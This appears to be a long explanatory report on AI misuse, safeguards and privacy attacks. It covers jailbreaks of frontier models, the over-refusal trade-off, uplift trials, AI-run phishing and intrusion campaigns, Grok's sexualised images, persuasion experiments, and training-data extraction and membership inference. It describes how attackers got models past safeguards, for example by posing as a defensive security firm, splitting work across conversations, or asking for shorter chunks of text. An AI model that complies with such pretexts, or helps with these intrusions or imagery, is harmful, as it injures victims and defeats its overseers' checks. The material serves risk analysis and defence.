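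Cybersecurity is now one of the better defended subjects. Even so, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its filters, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for 29 days. A provider that finds a jailbreak first can block it before anyone shares it. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again.

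### The newest models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour a new model. For its fixed test set covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that worked on earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse.

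Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had never used in training. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a set limit. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests left out the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure how well the refusal training holds by itself, not how likely a harmful answer is to reach a user.

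Outside testing can check figures like these, but it depends on companies granting access. The UK institute didn't receive Anthropic's latest model before its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It can still test the model afterwards, but users will already be able to exploit any weakness it finds.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

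One reported jailbreak took a major model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much stronger safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers at Amazon bypassed these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

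The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it says US government testers also judged the safeguards to be extremely strong.

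Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to be well disguised to get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past the filters within this margin but doesn't reach anything dangerous. More serious jailbreaks unlock a particular harmful behaviour or a whole class of them.

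No agreed scale existed for making this judgment during the dispute. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. The same jailbreak could score higher on a model with no equally capable competitors, so scores will need revision as other models improve.

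### The cost of refusing too much

Anthropic trained a new classifier to satisfy the government. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a provider can nearly always reduce successful attacks by accepting more of it.

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests is meaningful only alongside its compliance rate on harmless ones. The open-weight model in *Beam Model Technical Report* refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on its predecessors on both measures.

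Providers measure how often a filter blocks exchanges in real traffic. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million exchanges a day would block 5,000 of them. Some of those are real attacks, so the rate overstates the number of mistakes. The rate is also an average that includes requests for recipes and holiday plans, which never trigger the filter, so a chemist may be blocked every week even though the overall rate is low. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

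Safety filters may affect people with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expected the update to help people asking about laboratory results and symptoms, among other things. The 85% figure doesn't show how many switches remain or whether more harmful requests now get through.

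Refusals can also fall because the rules change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. A classifier can also block legitimate work while following its rules exactly. SecurityBrief UK lists penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems, among the activities that Fable 5's filters block by design. A tester under contract is refused just as an attacker would be, and a count of the classifier's errors would not include that refusal.

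### Models that anyone can download

All these filters run on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer and can leave the filters out. They can also remove the refusal training by training the model a little further. If a new jailbreak appears, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

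Beam's 88.9% therefore applies only to the model as its developer released it, and anyone can change how the model behaves. A more lasting approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the approach can be in practice.

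Filters on the leading closed models can still give governments and companies time to prepare for dangerous abilities. In late 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If a dangerous ability appears first in a well-defended closed model, people would have to wait roughly that long to get it from a model without filters. The delay shrinks if open models catch up, or if any closed model with the same ability has weak safeguards.

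## Harmful uses of a model's outputs

Refusals and filters work best when a request reveals its purpose, but many harmful requests don't. For example, a criminal posing as a supplier can ask an accounts clerk to note new bank details in an email identical to one the real supplier would send. A model that refused to write any such email would be of little use for ordinary office work.

A user can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an Anthropic report, describes a unit in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The unit spread the work over separate conversations so that no single prompt showed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some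 requests and missed others. The unit test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had produced a working weapon.

Even a request that states its purpose may leave the user's intentions unclear. Anthropic also described five cases of possible help with biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company could not establish that any of them meant harm. One asked for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have given the chikungunya virus new abilities.

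### Uplift needs a baseline

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available, so anyone claiming uplift has to specify the alternative, such as a search engine, a hired expert or last year's model. A model's answer can provide a lot of uplift compared with a search engine and none compared with an open-weight model that gives the same answer. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison when it called the Fable 5 jailbreak minor.

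Researchers usually report the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ is the chance without it. A ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 0.1% to 0.2%, so it is hard to interpret without the two rates.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and considers an attacker's speed, scale and depth. But its investigators see only what attackers did with Claude, so they have to guess what the same people would have done without it. A randomised trial can measure this with a control group.

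### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

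The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

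The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

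The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with a small hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit, though the estimated probability that the true ratio is above 1 is 85.5%.

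Partial progress gives some evidence that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

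Computer-based tests give a very different picture. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a difficult virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The novices with models scored only about half as high as the models alone, even though the test required no lab work.

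One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also points to bad advice. It re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choosing fragments, a step that a computer could do. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the model group who requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

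That figure may overstate the others' prospects, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, better advice could clearly have given more participants a chance.

### What the trial can show about newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift.

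The newest models still have weaknesses in planning laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The grading rewards agreement with the laboratory's decision, so an agent could lose points for a reasonable alternative. The agents also worked without a human partner, and their responses to short hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

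The 2025 trial is therefore still useful as a measure of how hard the work is for novices, and as a warning against inferring laboratory skill from test scores. Its upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to late 2026, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer trials are slow to arrive. Someone who had worked on the trial wrote in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

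### Fraud and phishing

A scammer's main cost has been labour, because somebody has to research each victim, write a message tailored to them and answer the replies. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 loses £200 to a scam, and each personal message takes 50p of a writer's time. A thousand messages cost £500 and bring in £200, so the scam loses money. If a model cuts the cost to 1p per message, a thousand messages cost £10 and the scam makes a profit of £190, even though the messages are no more convincing.

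Anthropic reports that a group it calls GTG-20006 automated most of its phishing work. The group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for people who fell for them. Members of the group stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The group obtained mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

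These were real thefts, but they don't show whether the emails were better than ones the group could have written by hand. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage, and such groups were phishing successfully long before language models. The clearest benefit to the group is saved staff time. The same report mentions a network of fake dating apps, where the time saved could be larger because the fraud depends on long conversations with each victim.

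### Computer intrusion

An intruder breaking into a company's network repeatedly examines a system, tries something, reads the result and chooses what to do next. An AI agent can do this without a person directing each step, while its operator chooses targets and decides what to steal.

The best-known case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. The group tried to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

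Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account and complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies look for the same attackers. The figure of 80% to 90% for Claude's share of the work is also hard to interpret. An agent can complete nine steps out of ten while a person does the one that takes skill, such as choosing a weak target or noticing that a result is false. The figure also doesn't establish that the group needed Claude to do the job.

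Anthropic's 2026 report gives outsiders more to check. It names the malware that GTG-20006 used and describes how the group compromised suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July. GTG-20006 also used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any malware they detected. Defenders have long relied on the effort attackers must spend replacing detected tools, and automation reduces that effort.

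A set of data thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, shows this speed even more clearly. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. In another, the intruders went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop reported the claim as the end of state hackers' advantage in skill. GTG-20006 is weak support for the claim because it appears to be a state group that was already skilled. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates fits the claim better, since he took part in serious breaches even though he carelessly left his own server address and several credentials exposed. A stronger test would compare how far people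 with no record of intrusions get with a model and without one.

### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users did not need a jailbreak, because image editing was a built-in feature.

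Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a broader estimate of about 3.0 million sexualised images over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time, used AI to help classify the sample, and scaled up the result, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

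With a sample this large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, but classification errors could shift it far more. The group's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, and chance could shift it by a fifth. The total covers sexualised images in general, so it doesn't show how many depicted a real person who had not consented.

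X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The Center's count ends on 8 January, so it can't show whether the restrictions worked.

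Before Grok, people could make such images with editing software or specialised apps. Grok made it as easy as replying to a post and published the image where the victim and her acquaintances might see it.

### Persuasion

A charity advocate and a con artist can use the same persuasive skills, so a model that is good at persuasion is useful to both. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to test how persuasive current models are. The UK AI Security Institute funded the research, and several of the team work there.

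In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned them an AI or human persuader without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The figures below are in percentage points, and each group's effect is relative to the control group.

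| Human persuaders | Their own effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

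When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims did so less well. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

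A scammer who uses an AI to pose as a person has to keep it to human writing speed, because 300 words in under a second would reveal the AI. But an AI that writes at human speed still did about as well as a coached champion, and the scammer could run thousands of such conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Giving away a £1 bonus is easier than parting with savings, so the threefold advantage may not carry over to large donations or fraud.

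Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud, where the effect has to last only until the victim pays, than for political campaigns, which would have to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

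The participants were paid volunteers, and in the attitude experiments they talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would stop replying much sooner, and a friend might well be more persuasive than any of these strangers.

### What companies can see

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports similar to Anthropic's. These reports are the main source of information on how real attackers use models. However, a company can report only what it has detected on its own services, and the cases it detects may differ from the ones it misses.

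Suppose 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful criminals use a model, and its provider catches 800 of the careless ones but only 50 of the careful ones. Anyone who took those 850 cases as typical would conclude that 94% of criminal users are careless, when the true share is half.

Detection can skew even a large set of cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Requests for malware may be easier to detect than requests for a polite email, so the share among all criminal users could be much lower. For its September report, Anthropic chose cases for their novelty from the misuse it had detected, and the report states that they "aren't typical misuse".

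The absence of cases is equally ambiguous. In that report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. The models' stronger safeguards may have kept criminals away, or the criminals who got through may have been the hardest to detect.

A provider also can't see what people do with its model's output afterwards. unwire.hk describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to do the engineering for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so closing his account didn't affect it.

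Independent evidence helps most when it comes from a source with a different view of the events. Anthropic saw the instructions that GTG-20006 gave to Claude, while Microsoft described the theft and the malware. Neither company could have made its evidence match the other's just by choosing which of its own users to report.

### New harm or cheaper harm

Security specialists disagree about whether models enable harm that would otherwise not happen or mostly help people do what they already did at lower cost. A rough formula shows where the two views differ:

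expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Models can increase harm by lowering criminals' costs, which leads to more attempts, or by giving criminals new abilities, which make an attempt more damaging or more likely to succeed, sometimes when it had no chance before. Criminals may instead use models to make the same number of attempts with fewer staff. A threat report would then describe a lot of AI use even though victims lost no more than before.

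Anthropic's account of opportunistic hacking mostly supports the view that costs have fallen. Anthropic says that criminals scoured the internet for weak systems before AI, and that AI has increased the scale and severity of these attacks. unwire.hk describes a similar case in surveillance, where a Chinese religious affairs unit replaced several teams of analysts with one office that produces thousands of reports a month. We can't tell whether more people came under investigation without knowing how many reports the old teams wrote.

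Evidence that AI gives people a new ability would have to show them succeeding at something they couldn't do with the best other means. Hong and colleagues looked for this in 2025 and did not find it, though their trial could have missed a moderate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to finding it, since their AI beat the best human persuaders they could recruit. But the AI's advantage came from writing faster, and a team of researchers and typists might partly match that speed at far greater expense.

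Records from victims could help settle the question, because banks and hospitals count losses whether or not an AI company noticed the attacker. If AI mainly helps fraudsters by providing cheap labour, frauds that need long conversations should grow faster than frauds that don't, such as copying cards at a cash machine. A rise in all types of fraud would be weaker evidence, since recessions and new payment systems can also cause that.

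The evidence so far suggests that models mainly make harm cheaper to carry out, though persuasion is a partial exception. Such harm can still be very serious, as the Grok images show, but providers have useful ways to limit it. Charging a fee, slowing the service or closing an account can make a scam unprofitable again. These measures protect much less against someone who needs a model's help only once to build a weapon.

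## Recovering training data from a model's answers

Some users query a model to recover the data it was trained on. Developers train language models on web pages, books and code, and sometimes on private records such as customer emails. Models can repeat parts of this data in answers to ordinary queries.

### Why training leaves traces

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that each actual next token in a passage becomes more probable. The model's loss on a passage is the average of −ln(probability) over the passage's tokens, using the probability the model assigned to each one. A loss of 2.0 means a typical token had a probability of about 14%. Passages from the training data tend to have a slightly lower loss than similar passages outside it. A passage repeated hundreds of times in the training data can have a loss close to zero.

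*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists repetition among the factors that increase memorisation, along with larger models, longer prompts and rare or unique text. Rarity matters because a model can predict a cliché from general patterns but can lower its loss on a serial number only by retaining the number itself.

Several terms in this area are easy to confuse:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
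| Memorisation | The model retains particular training examples closely enough to reproduce them | A model can complete a software licence word for word |
| Extraction | An attacker gets memorised text out of the model | A user recovers a chapter of a novel |
| Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data | An insurer learns that a patient's file helped train a hospital's model |
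| Model inversion | An attacker reconstructs what the inputs behind a certain output look like | A user obtains a blurry face for a name in a face recognition system |
| Attribute inference | An attacker works out a personal fact from other information | A user has a model guess a writer's home city from her comments |

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a blank or random picture and keeps changing it to raise the model's score for one label, such as a person's name. The result can resemble that person if all the training pictures with that label show the same face. For a label such as "dog", the result is only a sort of average of the training pictures.

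Attribute inference doesn't require memorisation, so defences against memorisation don't prevent it. A model can guess where someone lives from their complaint about a particular tram line, even if its training data contained nothing about that person.

### How many samples an extraction takes

To test for extraction, researchers usually give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A single attempt can be misleading because models choose tokens partly at random. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that accounts for the number of attempts. If one sample reproduces the passage with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples does is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attacks.

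If p is 0.1%, an attacker who draws 3,000 samples has about a 95% chance of getting the passage at least once. A test with one sample would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Memorisation can be strong even when p is this low, since a model that gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% produces the whole passage only about 0.1% of the time.

The formula fits better here than for jailbreaks, because samples drawn with the same prompt and settings are independent. But an attacker who doesn't already know the passage has to recognise it among 3,000 outputs. Membership inference can help with that.

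### Membership inference as a likelihood-ratio test

The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some on data that includes the record and some on data that doesn't. They note the loss each model has on the record, then ask which group the target's loss fits better:

Λ = Pr(loss | member) / Pr(loss | non-member).

Suppose the losses follow bell curves with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3, centred on 2.0 for members and 2.6 for non-members. The target's loss is 2.1, which is 0.1 from one centre and 0.5 from the other. Then

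Λ = exp((0.5² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.3²)) = exp(1.33) ≈ 3.8.

A loss of 2.1 is therefore 3.8 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who initially put the chance of membership at 50% should raise that estimate to 79%, while one who started at 0.1% should raise it to only about 0.4%.

The attacker must also choose a threshold below which to call a record a member. Say they test 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in a hospital's training data:

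| Threshold | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below 2.30 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| Loss below 1.67 | 14 | 10 | 58% |

On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the looser threshold would be 84% accurate and the stricter one only 57%. But the stricter one would be far more useful to a blackmailer, or to an author trying to prove in court that a company trained on her book. An attack's false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags, therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

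Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC in this invented example is about 0.92, much higher than attacks on large language models achieve in careful tests.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to extract training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In their simplest attack, they generated 200,000 texts and examined those to which the model assigned the highest probability. They found a software licence, a streaming site's user guidelines, and Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. Everything they recovered this way had probably appeared many times in the training data. The method also selected a lot of repetitive text.

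Researchers had previously confirmed about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2 by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues checked GPT-2's output for copies automatically and found 165,628 different memorised 50-token strings. These strings can overlap, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but checking by hand had missed most of what the model could reproduce.

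The same team also got ChatGPT to output training text. The longest copied string was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

### Membership inference on a large scale

A full likelihood-ratio test takes a lot of compute, because training each reference model can take as much as training the target. Hayes and colleagues ran the test on fairly small models. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of up to 100 million web texts, so they knew which texts each model was trained on.

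With 128 reference models, the attack had an AUC below 0.7 against every model trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over a suitable amount of data. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models barely helped, so the attack was probably close to its limit. Training with more passes over the same data made a bigger difference, raising the AUC for one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

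Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members for one model, and 713 of them were. Half of all the candidate texts were members, so even for the attack's most confident guesses, the odds of membership were only about 2.5 times the odds for a randomly chosen candidate.

A text can leave a detectable trace in a model without being recoverable. None of the 713 texts was practical to extract. The easiest had about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in any one sample, so an attacker would need about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of extracting it.

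For larger models, researchers use attacks that need less compute and no reference models. Some of these seemed to work well, with AUCs around 0.8, but many of the tests took members from before 2017 and non-members from after 2023, so an attack could succeed just by detecting recent words.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed that clue by matching members to non-members in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. A classifier that read the texts without access to the model did no better than chance at telling them apart, which confirmed that the matching had worked.

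The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of the simplest did as well as any. It compares the model's loss on a text with how much ordinary compression software can shrink that text. School-level maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. The attacks need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Whole books from commercial models

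Commercial chatbots are harder to extract from than raw models because their developers train them to answer questions rather than continue a text, and add refusals and filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them on 13 books. They supplied a few opening words, and if the model continued correctly, they kept asking for more without providing any further text. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows:

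| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Needed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | Not needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | Not needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Needed |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced.

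*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The team mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, but most of the experiments still recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in the models' training data, and none of the models could continue it. The team told the companies about the results in September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later.

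### Email addresses and phone numbers

It is harder to prove that a model has memorised a personal detail, because the model may have guessed it. If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and the domain example.org, a model can output anna.berg@example.org even if that address was not in its training data.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave models the text that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data, and measured how much of the address or number that text already contained. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained about 90% of a correctly completed email address. When the prompt contained less than half of the address, the success rate fell almost to zero. Luo and colleagues conclude that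 earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk.

That conclusion may not hold for larger models. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models on 200 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails. They excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern based on the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, correctly gave 15.5% of the addresses within ten attempts each.

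The researchers then trained the model further on general-knowledge questions that contained no personal data, and its success rate rose to 37.0%. It recovered none of the made-up addresses included as a check, so it wasn't just guessing more. Its refusal rate didn't change, so a developer who checked only refusals before release would have missed the increase. An ordinary user can't retrain a company's hosted model, but the company could cause the same effect by accident.

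The two studies are compatible if repetition and model size explain the difference. The Enron emails have been public for years and, unlike most people's phone numbers, have probably entered training data many times. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only one type of detail from this source, so we can't infer much from their 37.0% about someone whose address appears on a single web page.

### Removing copies and filtering answers

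Because repetition increases memorisation, developers deduplicate the data, removing repeated documents before training. Deduplication works best against exact copies, but *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that approximate copies also cause memorisation. A song quoted on hundreds of fan pages can survive deduplication because the comments around it differ from page to page. Developers can also delete names and phone numbers from the data, which reduces leakage but may not eliminate it.

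An output filter compares the model's answer with a collection of protected text and blocks long matches. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They got past filters partly by asking for shorter pieces of text. GPT-4.1 sometimes fulfilled a request that it had refused earlier.

Filters are poorly suited to personal data. A phone number is far shorter than the passages a copyright filter detects, and the provider would have to keep a list of everyone's private details to check answers against.

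Refusals and filters leave the memorised text in the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that after further training on the ordinary task of expanding plot summaries, commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not part of that training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

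Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. To meet the definition, developers calculate how each training example would change the parameters, scale down any change that exceeds a set size to cap that example's influence, and add random noise to the total to hide the influence that remains.

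The definition limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, the likelihood ratio Λ can't exceed e^ε. If a record was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the attacker's accuracy can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Budget ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Best possible accuracy | Most members an attacker can find with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
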